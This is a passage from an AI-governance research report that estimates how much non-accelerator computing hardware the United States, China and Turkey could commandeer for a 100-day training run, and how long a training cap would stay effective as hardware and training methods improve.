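| European Union | 390 | 3,400 | 900 | 140 | 4,800 | 15% | Medium |
| Japan | 120 | 950 | 270 | 45 | 1,400 | 4% | Low |
| India | 60 | 760 | 630 | 30 | 1,500 | 5% | Low |
| Russia | 45 | 570 | 180 | 10 | 800 | 2% | Low |
| Turkey | 15 | 190 | 90 | 5 | 300 | 1% | Very low |
| All others | 430 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 120 | 8,400 | 26% | Low |

Medium confidence means the true total is probably within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, low means within a factor of 2, and very low means within a factor of 3. Supercomputers with custom chips add only 25 EFLOPS worldwide, nearly all of which is in China and included in the Chinese total.

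The server shares for the United States and China follow CAICT. The European Union's share is the Tony Blair Institute's 60% minus the shares of North America, Britain and other non-members. The smaller states' shares are guesses based mainly on the size of their economies. CAICT's data give this approach some support, since 17 of the 20 countries with the most computing capacity in 2023 were also among the 20 largest economies.

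The shares for PCs and consoles are rough judgements based on recent sales. The United States buys about 27% of the world's PCs and probably more than a third of its consoles. China buys only about 16% of the PCs and very few consoles, but probably has a quarter of the gaming cards. Russia also has more gaming PCs than would be expected from the size of its economy. The phone figures account for differences in phone speed, as in the calculation for India.

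The US holds a large share of older accelerators because Google and Amazon keep most of their own chips there. China has the H20s, which provide about 210 of its 350 EFLOPS.

### General hardware and AI chips compared

General hardware is spread much more evenly across countries than AI chips. The next table applies Epoch AI's shares since 2022 to the projected 53 million H100e of accelerators sold by the end of 2026. Both computing power columns show peak 16-bit speeds in EFLOPS.

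| | Outside frontier AI chips | AI accelerators | Share outside frontier AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8,300 | 38,000 | 18% |
| China | 7,000 | 5,300 | 57% |
| All other countries | 17,200 | 9,500 | 64% |

China's accelerator total may be too high. The official 2,592 EFLOPS for September equals about 2.6 million H100s, half of what the table implies for the end of the year. Some of the gap could be smuggled chips or chips that buyers haven't installed yet. If the official figure is closer to the truth, general hardware makes up about 70% of China's computing power.

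An agreement that removed only accelerators would therefore change the balance between states. The United States now has almost four times China's combined peak speed, but without accelerators it would have about 1.2 times as much. A state with few accelerators, such as Russia, would keep nearly all of its computing power. Russia's general hardware has a peak speed equal to that of about 800,000 H100s, and Turkey's is equal to that of about 300,000.

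However, peak speed overstates how much computing power poorer states could use for training, relative to richer ones, because a larger share of their capacity is in devices that are hard to use for it. Phones and tablets provide over 40% of India's total, compared with 11% of the United States'. Servers, which are already in data centres, provide 4% of India's total and 13% of the United States'.

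## How much one state could take over, compared with a frontier training run

The United States could probably turn about 0.4% of its computing hardware outside frontier AI chips into sustained work on a single training run. In 100 days that would be roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth of a current frontier run and six times the largest run of 2023. China could supply about 70% as much, and a mid-sized state such as Turkey between 1% and 2% as much. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because no government has ever commandeered computers on this scale.

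### The five factors

The usable share of a country's hardware is a product:

usable share = reach × suitability × hours × utilisation × linking efficiency

- **Reach** is the share of the hardware that the government could get hold of.
- **Suitability** is the share of this hardware that could usefully train a large model.
- **Hours** is the fraction of the 100 days for which the machines would be free to train.
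- **Utilisation** is the fraction of its peak speed that a single machine sustains.
- **Linking efficiency** is the share of the training work that survives when many machines work on one model.

The shares refer to computing power, not to the number of machines. The five factors multiply, so losses build up quickly. If each were 50%, about 3% of the peak would be left.

### What the law allows a government to reach

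In the United States, the main tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under it, the president can require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other business, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

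Under the Act, the government could plausibly order Amazon or Google to sell it server time before serving other customers, but it would have to pay. Cloud companies probably own about half of all general servers, so if orders freed half of theirs, the government would get 25% of the total. Older accelerators would be easier to obtain because Google and Amazon hold most of them, so 50% is a reasonable central estimate of the share the government could use. The Act does not obviously authorize collecting gaming PCs from people's homes, though Congress could pass a broader law in a war.

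China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further. Once the legislature has decided on mobilisation, the state may requisition equipment and premises from organisations and individuals, who must comply and are entitled to compensation. The law exempts people's homes and household necessities, but a gaming PC may or may not count as a necessity. Turkey's National Defence Obligations Law of 1939 gives its government similar powers during mobilisation or war.

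### State ownership and China's computing network

The Chinese state already owns part of the hardware, so it would not need to requisition everything. The three big telecom operators are state-owned and run large AI centres. CAICT's 2025 report on AI computing centres lists 13 regional sites that China Mobile has brought into service, and a single cluster in Harbin with 6.9 EFLOPS. Local governments and state investment companies have built many other centres. But internet companies account for 53% of the use of AI computing power in China, and government, telecoms and education together for 17%.

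China is also building a national network for sharing computing power. The industry ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (MIIT, 2023) called for platforms that could schedule work across regions and different types of hardware. By August 2025 the network included platforms from ten provinces and cities and more than 100 providers, according to *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025).

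These platforms reach only part of the hardware. CAICT reports that Shanghai's platform had just over 18 EFLOPS in July 2025, when the city had 100 EFLOPS of AI capacity. Some of the platform's capacity was in other provinces, so it covered less than 18% of Shanghai's own hardware. Providers join to find customers, and joining gives the state no right to their machines. But the platforms give officials software for sending jobs to the machines and a working list of what exists. The United States has no equivalent. The central estimates of reach, 40% for servers and 60% for older accelerators, reflect this advantage and the broader law.

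### What people would volunteer

For home computers, the best evidence on voluntary pooling is Folding@home, a project that simulates the movement of proteins on volunteers' machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives its peak, which came in 2020 during the pandemic, as 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That was more than the 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined. Over 100 days it comes to

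2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about what GPT-4 took to train. However, the Folding@home volunteers' computers worked on separate pieces of the problem and did not need to exchange data, so the figure does not include losses from linking machines together.

Folding@home drew on very little of the world's hardware in 2020, even though its cause was unusually popular. AI Impacts estimated that the world's GPUs had a combined capacity of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in early 2023. The stock was smaller in 2020, so Folding@home probably delivered about a thousandth of that year's capacity. If the volunteers' machines sustained half their peak speed, they made up about 0.2% of the stock.

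A government could get more computing power by paying for it. Reaching 5% of US gaming PCs would yield about 350,000 high-end graphics cards, at a cost of around $1 billion if each card cost $3,000. The earlier IAPS study of stockpiling also found that collecting hundreds of thousands of cards was feasible. For China, whose government has stronger powers, the central estimate of the share reached is 8%.

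### Which machines could train a large model

Servers with matrix units provide about three-quarters of the 16-bit speed of all servers, and the rest are too slow to be worth using. Most of the older accelerators' capacity comes from Google's TPUv5e, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's H20, which have fast links to neighbouring chips. The T4 and similar cards are less useful, and a central value of 70% allows for some of them.

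High-end graphics cards make up only 15% of the combined capacity of PCs and consoles. Consoles run only approved software, and integrated graphics units are too weak. The calculation excludes phones and tablets because heat, memory and upload speed would limit them to about 0.4% of their peak capacity, even if a government reached all of them.

### The cost of taking servers

Large cloud sites run at about 50% load, so a government could use part of their idle time with little disruption to anyone. To use more, it would have to displace customers. Banks and hospitals tend to run their servers at lower loads, but they need those machines to work at any moment.

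A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gives some idea of the damage. In July 2024 it disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, most of them for hours or days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, with healthcare and banking losing the most. A training run on a quarter of US servers would occupy nearly 8 million machines for 100 days. The comparison is loose, since many of the machines in the outage were PCs and a government would choose its servers more carefully.

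After all five factors, those 8 million servers would do the work of only about 17,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 in the low $2s an hour during 2024, and prices have since risen. At $2.50 an hour, renting 17,000 H100s for 100 days would cost about $100 million. A government would therefore take over ordinary servers only if it couldn't get accelerators, for example because an agreement had removed them.

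The share of time the servers would spend training depends on how much disruption the government accepts. Using only idle time, with a reserve for busy periods, would give perhaps 30% of the hours, while clearing the machines completely would give about 90%. The central value is 50%. For older accelerators it is 70%, because stopping the jobs on them would do less harm. CAICT describes utilisation at Chinese centres as very uneven, especially at state-built sites, but reports that an AI centre in Ningbo is over 80% used. For gaming cards, the central value is also 50%, mainly because collecting and installing them would take up much of the 100 days.

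### What linking costs

Machines that train one model together normally exchange results after every step, which can be impractically slow over ordinary networks. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges in a full training run would take 5,000 years.

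A method called DiLoCo cuts the traffic up to 500-fold:

1. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for as many as 500 steps.
2. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
3. The sites average these changes, apply them to a shared copy and continue from there.

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged change improves the model less than the same work on a single site would. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. To make up for this, a run needs about 14% more computation each time the number of sites doubles. If the pattern held up to 10,000 sites, which nobody has tested, the run would need six times as much computation as a centralised one.

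Hardware failures add a second loss. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a later version of the method from Google, lets the other sites continue when one stops. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. If all of them train a single copy, the cluster spends only 40% of its time on useful work, even when it can drop failed chips and continue. Splitting them into 16 groups, each with its own copy, raises this to 86%. The team used only thousands of physical chips.

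Tests on real networks have involved few sites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, without loss of quality. CAICT reports that China Unicom kept over 95% of single-cluster efficiency across 300 kilometres, and that China Mobile kept over 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Both Chinese operators own their fibre, so their results are weak evidence for how well training would work across hundreds of sites on ordinary connections.

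A reasonable range for linking efficiency is 15% to 70%, with a central value of one-third. The top is close to the result for eight sites, and the bottom is close to the extrapolation to 10,000. One-third corresponds to about 280 sites, a plausible number of sizeable data centres for a large country.

The range assumes that a government would gather gaming cards into halls. An RTX 5090 can hold about two billion parameters during training, so a large model has to be split across many cards, which then exchange data for every token. At the 40 kilobytes per token assumed earlier for phones, a card running at 50% of its peak would have to upload 2.8 gigabits per second. A 60-megabit home connection would limit it to 2% of that speed. Compression could help. Epoch AI reports that a company called Pluralis has shrunk this kind of traffic by up to 100 times, though only for models of about 8 billion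 parameters.

### The values together

The table gives low, central and high values for each factor. Utilisation comes from the earlier single-device figures.

| Factor | Servers | Older accelerators | PCs and consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, United States | 10%, 25%, 60% | 25%, 50%, 90% | 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Reach, China and Turkey | 20%, 40%, 80% | 40%, 60%, 90% | 2%, 8%, 30% |
| Suitability | 60%, 75%, 90% | 50%, 70%, 90% | 10%, 15%, 25% |
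| Hours | 30%, 50%, 90% | 50%, 70%, 95% | 30%, 50%, 90% |
| Utilisation | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20%, 40%, 50% | 30%, 50%, 70% |
| Linking efficiency | 15%, 33%, 70% | 15%, 33%, 70% | 15%, 33%, 70% |

Most of the values for reach and hours are judgements. The evidence supports their order of magnitude and not much more.

### How large frontier runs are

The leading developers don't publish how many FLOP they use to train their models, so nearly all figures for frontier runs are outside estimates. Epoch AI grades its estimates, and calls one high-precision if it can work from the model's parameter count and dataset size, as with Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. It grades its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as low-precision and its entry for GPT-4.1 as speculative.

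The largest training run of 2023 was probably Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which outside estimates put at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known run of 2025 is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A newer model doesn't always take more compute to train than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and focused on later stages of training.

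The size of the largest 2026 runs has to be inferred, and there are three ways to do it:

- **From the trend:** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so by the end of 2026 the trend leads to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.
- **From data centres:** Epoch AI calculates that one of the largest sites of late 2025, Microsoft's in Atlanta, could sustain about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit training. In 100 days it would perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP.
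- **From a laboratory's fleet:** OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used about half of them for research and training. If a third of that half worked on one model for 100 days, at 8 bits and 30% utilisation, the run would come to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

A central value of 3 × 10^27 fits all three reasonably well. The upper limit is about 8 × 10^27, which the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 (1.5 million H100e), could perform in 100 days at 30% utilisation. The lower limit is perhaps 10^27.

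Even the trend may not hold for 2026. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each one predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The cause could be larger runs, better methods or both. If better methods account for much of it, a comparison in FLOP understates how far ahead the leading developers are of a government without those methods.

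### The share spent on reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours the successful attempts. Sources disagree widely about how much computation each stage uses. CAICT puts pretraining at 90% to 99% of the total. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online commentary, gives a rough guess that developers of the leading models of late 2025 used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

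CAICT's figure probably describes earlier models. The guess of about half fits better with OpenAI's emphasis on later training stages for GPT-5, but no leading developer has confirmed a figure for 2026. Reinforcement learning could plausibly take up a tenth to a half of a current run.

The split matters for scattered hardware because machines can generate attempts with little communication. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on more than 800 machines, connected over the internet, to improve INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. If reinforcement learning made up half of a run's computation and had the same ratio, loosely linked machines could do 40% of the total. Each group of machines would still need enough memory to hold the whole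 model.

### The fleets behind the runs

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100e.

| Laboratory | Central | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Inferred from Google's total |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | A rival's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts |
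| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Inferred from Meta's total |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Estimates of its data centres |

Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in gigawatts of electrical power. To convert this to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling when OpenAI expanded. It also assumes that the figure most likely covers only the computing equipment, not the cooling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate based on power.

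The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on an OpenAI memo to its own investors, which is not a neutral source. Anthropic's reported cloud spending, about 42% of OpenAI's for the year, suggests a lower figure, while the capacity of Amazon data centres built for Anthropic supports a total above one million.

The fleets have grown a lot since. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and expected their computing power to roughly quadruple. OpenAI would then have around 7 million H100e.

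### Three states, 100 days

The calculation for the older accelerators in the United States is

800 EFLOPS × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.33 ≈ 26 EFLOPS

The next table applies the central values to the national stocks estimated earlier. The middle columns show effective sustained speeds in EFLOPS.

| | Servers | Older accelerators | PCs and consoles | Total | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
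| United States | 6.9 | 26 | 3.4 | 36 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| China | 8.4 | 14 | 3.6 | 26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Turkey | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

The US total equals the output of about 92,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. China's equals about 65,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 105,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2. The table leaves out China's LineShine supercomputer, which would add about 2 EFLOPS.

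Older accelerators provide over 70% of the usable computing power, though they make up only a tenth of the US stock at peak. PCs and consoles make up two-thirds of the stock but provide less than a tenth of the usable power.

The lognormal method used for the world total also gives ranges for these results. For US accelerators, the combined uncertainty in the five factors and the stock gives a 90% range from the central value divided by 3.5 to the central value multiplied by 3.5. The linking and reach factors add the most uncertainty. The same range is reasonable for the US total. For China the multiple is about 3, because reach is less uncertain, and for Turkey it is about 4.5, because its stock is poorly known.

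The final table compares the results with a current frontier run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, Grok 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

| Case | FLOP in 100 days | Share of a current frontier run | Share of the largest 2025 run | Share of the largest 2023 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, low | 9 × 10^25 | 3% | 18% | 1.8 times |
| United States, central | 3.1 × 10^26 | 10% | 63% | 6 times |
| United States, high | 1.1 × 10^27 | 37% | 2.2 times | 22 times |
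| China, low | 7 × 10^25 | 2% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| China, central | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7% | 44% | 4 times |
| China, high | 6.7 × 10^26 | 22% | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| Turkey, low | 1 × 10^24 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Turkey, central | 4.6 × 10^24 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Turkey, high | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.7% | 4% | 42% |

These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the size of the current frontier run, which could be anywhere from a third to almost three times the central value. A government could also train for longer than 100 days, and 300 days would triple every FLOP figure in the table. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training since 2018 to longer runs. Turkey might do somewhat better than its central value because it would have fewer sites to link. With 20 sites, it would keep about 56% of its training work instead of a third.

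### Whether the reserve is too scattered to matter

Past attempts to train models over the internet support the view that scattered hardware is no threat. The largest runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total, and Epoch AI found that the largest active network sustained only 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Epoch AI considers the technical problems solvable but concludes that such networks are unlikely to match the computing power of frontier training runs this decade.

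Unlike those networks, a government can compel companies and move hardware. But the calculation still supports the sceptics about today's frontier. No state would catch up with the leading laboratories by commandeering office servers and gaming PCs. Only 0.4% of the US stock is usable, and the central estimate is a tenth of a frontier run. If every factor in the US case took its high value at once, the total would be 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, barely more than one current run by one company.

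Whether a small fraction of the stock is enough depends on the goal. To match GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days using servers alone, the US government would need to take over about 8% of the country's servers, or 2.6 million machines, and China would need 11% of its own. To match Grok 4 the same way, the United States would need about twice as many servers as it has. Turkey could not match even GPT-4 with all of its servers.

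The sceptics' numbers are right for a comparison with today's frontier, but under an agreement that capped training, the relevant comparison would be with the cap. MIRI's draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. At the central rates, the United States would pass that limit in under 8 hours, China in about 11 hours and Turkey in 22 days.

These totals depend heavily on whether the agreement covers older accelerators, as MIRI's draft largely would. Without those chips, the US total would fall by more than two-thirds, to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and China's by about half, to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. China's total would then be slightly larger because its government has more servers within reach. Each state could still do about twice the computation of the largest training run of 2023, but only by taking over millions of servers that its economy depends on.

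## How uncovered computing power grows while frontier training is capped

A cap limits the size of legal training runs, but people keep buying phones, PCs and servers that the agreement doesn't count. If uncovered hardware can perform a tenth of the capped amount today, closing the gap through faster hardware alone would take roughly 9 to 16 years. Better training methods could close it in one to three years. How long a cap stays useful therefore depends much more on research into training methods than on how many devices people buy.

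### How long a gap lasts

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at K FLOP. An evader can get U FLOP/s of usable speed from uncovered hardware and is willing to train for T seconds, so it can perform U × T FLOP today. If U grows g-fold a year, the evader reaches the cap after

years = ln(K ÷ (U × T)) ÷ ln(g)

Shen and colleagues give a growth rate of 1.28-fold a year for edge devices, meaning phones, laptops and desktops. At that rate, a tenfold gap closes in

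ln(10) ÷ ln(1.28) = 2.303 ÷ 0.247 ≈ 9.3 years

Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability. If training each year needs a third as many FLOP as the year before, the evader's effective computing power grows 1.28 × 3 = 3.84-fold a year, and the gap closes in 1.7 years. The evader's hardware could then still perform only 15% of K, but that would be enough to train a model as capable as one that took K FLOP when the cap began.

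The formula matters only for higher caps or weaker actors, because on the central estimates large states could already exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If an agreement froze training at today's frontier of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the cap would be ten times what the United States could reach with uncovered computing power and about 650 times what Turkey could. Turkey would need 26 years to reach the cap if its hardware grew 1.28-fold a year, or just under five years if methods also became three times as efficient each year.

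### Faster chips or more of them

The 1.28-fold figure appears to describe how quickly devices get faster, not how quickly the world's stock grows. Shen and colleagues give 1.29-fold for desktops and 1.20-fold for phones and laptops. Based on their shipment figures, the average new phone became 23% faster each year from 2021 to 2024, while unit sales fell 3% a year. Starting in 2020 would give faster growth, but the assumed speed of phones from smaller makers almost quadruples between 2020 and 2021, which looks like a change of assumptions.

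Gaming cards have improved more slowly. Nvidia's popular RTX 3060 (2021), 4060 (2023) and 5060 (2025) reach about 25, 30 and 38 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, a gain of 10% a year. Third-quarter sales of desktop cards were about 12% lower in 2026 than in 2021, although cryptocurrency mining had inflated the 2021 figure.

For server processors, the table compares Intel's mid-range models of 2017 and 2025. It gives yearly growth as a multiple.

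| Hardware | Speed of new devices | Units sold | Capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.23 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Desktop gaming cards | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Laptops | 1.20 | 1.00 (assumed) | 1.20 |
| Server processors, 32-bit | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Server processors, 16-bit | 1.63 | 1.04 | 1.69 |

Nearly all the growth comes from faster chips. Servers' 16-bit capacity grew quickly because Intel introduced matrix units in 2023, a one-time step, so that pace won't continue. For uncovered hardware as a whole, 1.15-fold a year is a more realistic guess than 1.28-fold, and at that rate closing a tenfold gap would take 16 years. By comparison, AI accelerators' combined capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year.

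Usable capacity could shrink at first. Older accelerators provide about 26 of the 36 EFLOPS that the US government could plausibly use. If an agreement stopped production of these chips, most would wear out within about six years. Servers and PCs provide the other 10 EFLOPS, and at 15% annual growth they would need nine years to make up the loss.

### How quickly training methods improve

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from less than twofold to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain by finding newer models that match an older one's capability with less computation. The median is about tenfold a year, but individual cases range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". The 60-fold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up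 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fits a trend line for each level of capability and averages the slopes using subjective weights.

The estimates vary so much because developers rarely publish their training compute, so each trend line is based on only a few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Anson Ho, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Treating those two models as a trend would imply a fivefold efficiency gain each month, or 240 million-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold.

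Most of these figures measure how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. An evader could use distillation under a cap, because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets people keep running existing models. But distillation mostly helps an evader match the best existing model rather than surpass it.

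### Which gains would survive a cap

Some of the measured progress depended on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. By Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In an extrapolation to a large 2023 run, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain and all other improvements for about a tenfold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past gains would have been much smaller if training compute had not grown.

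The extrapolation is long because the largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP. Estimates at a fixed scale avoid it, and they are much lower than Ho's tenfold. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress is about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

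About twofold a year is therefore a reasonable guess for a world that capped training but left research alone. The table shows how long a gap would last at different rates if hardware improves 1.15-fold a year. The 1.3-fold row is an assumption about what restrictions on research might achieve.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years to close a tenfold gap | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
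|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 49 |
| 1.3-fold | 5.7 | 17 |
| 1.9-fold | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 10-fold | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | 0.5 | 1.6 |

A cap could also push researchers towards efficiency. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is concerned laboratories facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. Lorica also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

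The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss is weak evidence that such a burst has begun. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and a larger supply of chips within a few months. Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026, which fits that explanation.

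MIRI proposes restricting research as well as training. Its draft would ban work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient and allow only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

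Such measures might slow progress considerably but would work less well against small groups. The drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. One discovery could also undo years of restraint. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Improvements in data may be the hardest to police, because preparing text for training looks much like work that many companies do for other reasons.

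### Where the chips and memory would go

In 2025, AI accelerators used around 400,000 of the world's most advanced wafers, which yielded about 21 billion square millimetres of working chips. If factories had used that silicon for other products, the result would have depended on which ones:

- **Laptop and phone chips:** 21 billion × 0.03 TFLOP/s ≈ 630 EFLOPS
- **Gaming graphics chips:** 21 billion × 0.27 TFLOP/s ≈ 5,700 EFLOPS

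Other products from advanced wafers add about 9,000 EFLOPS a year, so the switch would have raised that by 7% to 63%. The top figure is unlikely because it requires buyers for 84 million extra graphics chips a year, which would more than double current sales. Even at 63%, the world's total computing power would grow more slowly, because the same silicon yielded 13,300 EFLOPS as accelerators.

How much production would move depends on the agreement. MIRI's draft lets factories keep making AI chips for running existing models, though its governing council could limit yearly output. A complete ban on new AI chips, which the drafters describe as a fallback, would free far more capacity.

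Memory production could shift from AI chips to consumer devices more easily than processor production. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips of the same basic type that PCs and phones use, and in 2026 AI companies' demand has made memory scarce for everyone else. The shortage is causing much of the expected fall in phone and graphics card sales, which slows the growth of uncovered hardware. A cap that reduced demand for AI chips would probably reverse this, making phones and graphics cards cheaper and letting manufacturers give them more memory.

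A cap could also change what manufacturers put in ordinary devices. IAPS notes that graphics chip makers have a reason to keep gaming cards poor at large AI tasks, because companies then have to buy expensive data-centre chips. That incentive could reverse, it says, if gaming cards became the only way to sell to China's AI market. An agreement that restricts accelerators but exempts gaming cards could have the same effect.

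Matrix units are already spreading without that push, because people want to run AI on their own devices. Recent iPhones have them, and so do some Intel laptop chips. The graphics units in those Intel chips exceed 30 TFLOP/s. If all 1.5 billion integrated graphics units in PCs reached 30 TFLOP/s, they would provide 45,000 EFLOP/s, more than all uncovered hardware does today. Replacing that many PCs would take six or seven years at current sales. But little of this capacity would be usable for a large training run.

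### Thresholds that tighten

The most direct remedy is to lower the limits as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, keeping the same assurance means dividing the cluster threshold by three each year. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. It would fall below the 16-bit speed of a single RTX 5090 before the end of the fourth year.

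Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. Each time a threshold was lowered, inspections would also become harder. The drafters think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

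Some object that a limit would infringe on liberty, because the government would be telling people how many computers they may own. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, accepts that something would be lost. It replies that nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so a strict limit would hamper only a few people, while a lax one could kill everyone. Anyone who doubts that advanced AI is so dangerous will find this unconvincing. Even if it is that dangerous, the claim that few people would be affected fails once the threshold is low enough to cover gaming PCs, which many millions of people own.

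A limit based on results would not need constant adjustment as pretraining methods improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an approach in which laboratories would not cross each loss limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Inspectors also can't use a loss limit to detect a hidden run, because they can't test a model they don't know exists.

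### Limits on consumer chips

Governments could instead require manufacturers to make consumer chips less useful for training. A card with 8 GB of memory can train a model of at most half a billion parameters, a quarter of the limit for an RTX 5090. Limiting memory would force an evader to split each model across more cards, and limiting the links between cards would slow the data moving between them. MIRI's draft allows such restrictions on chips in declared facilities. IAPS recommends a milder version, in which makers design gaming cards to be more clearly distinct from data-centre chips.

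The rule would burden gamers, video editors and scientists, most of whom never train a large model. It would also reduce privacy for people who want to run an AI model at home, because without plenty of memory they would have to send their data to a cloud company. Supporters can reply that the rule would apply in factories, so nobody would have to inspect a home or watch what its owner does.

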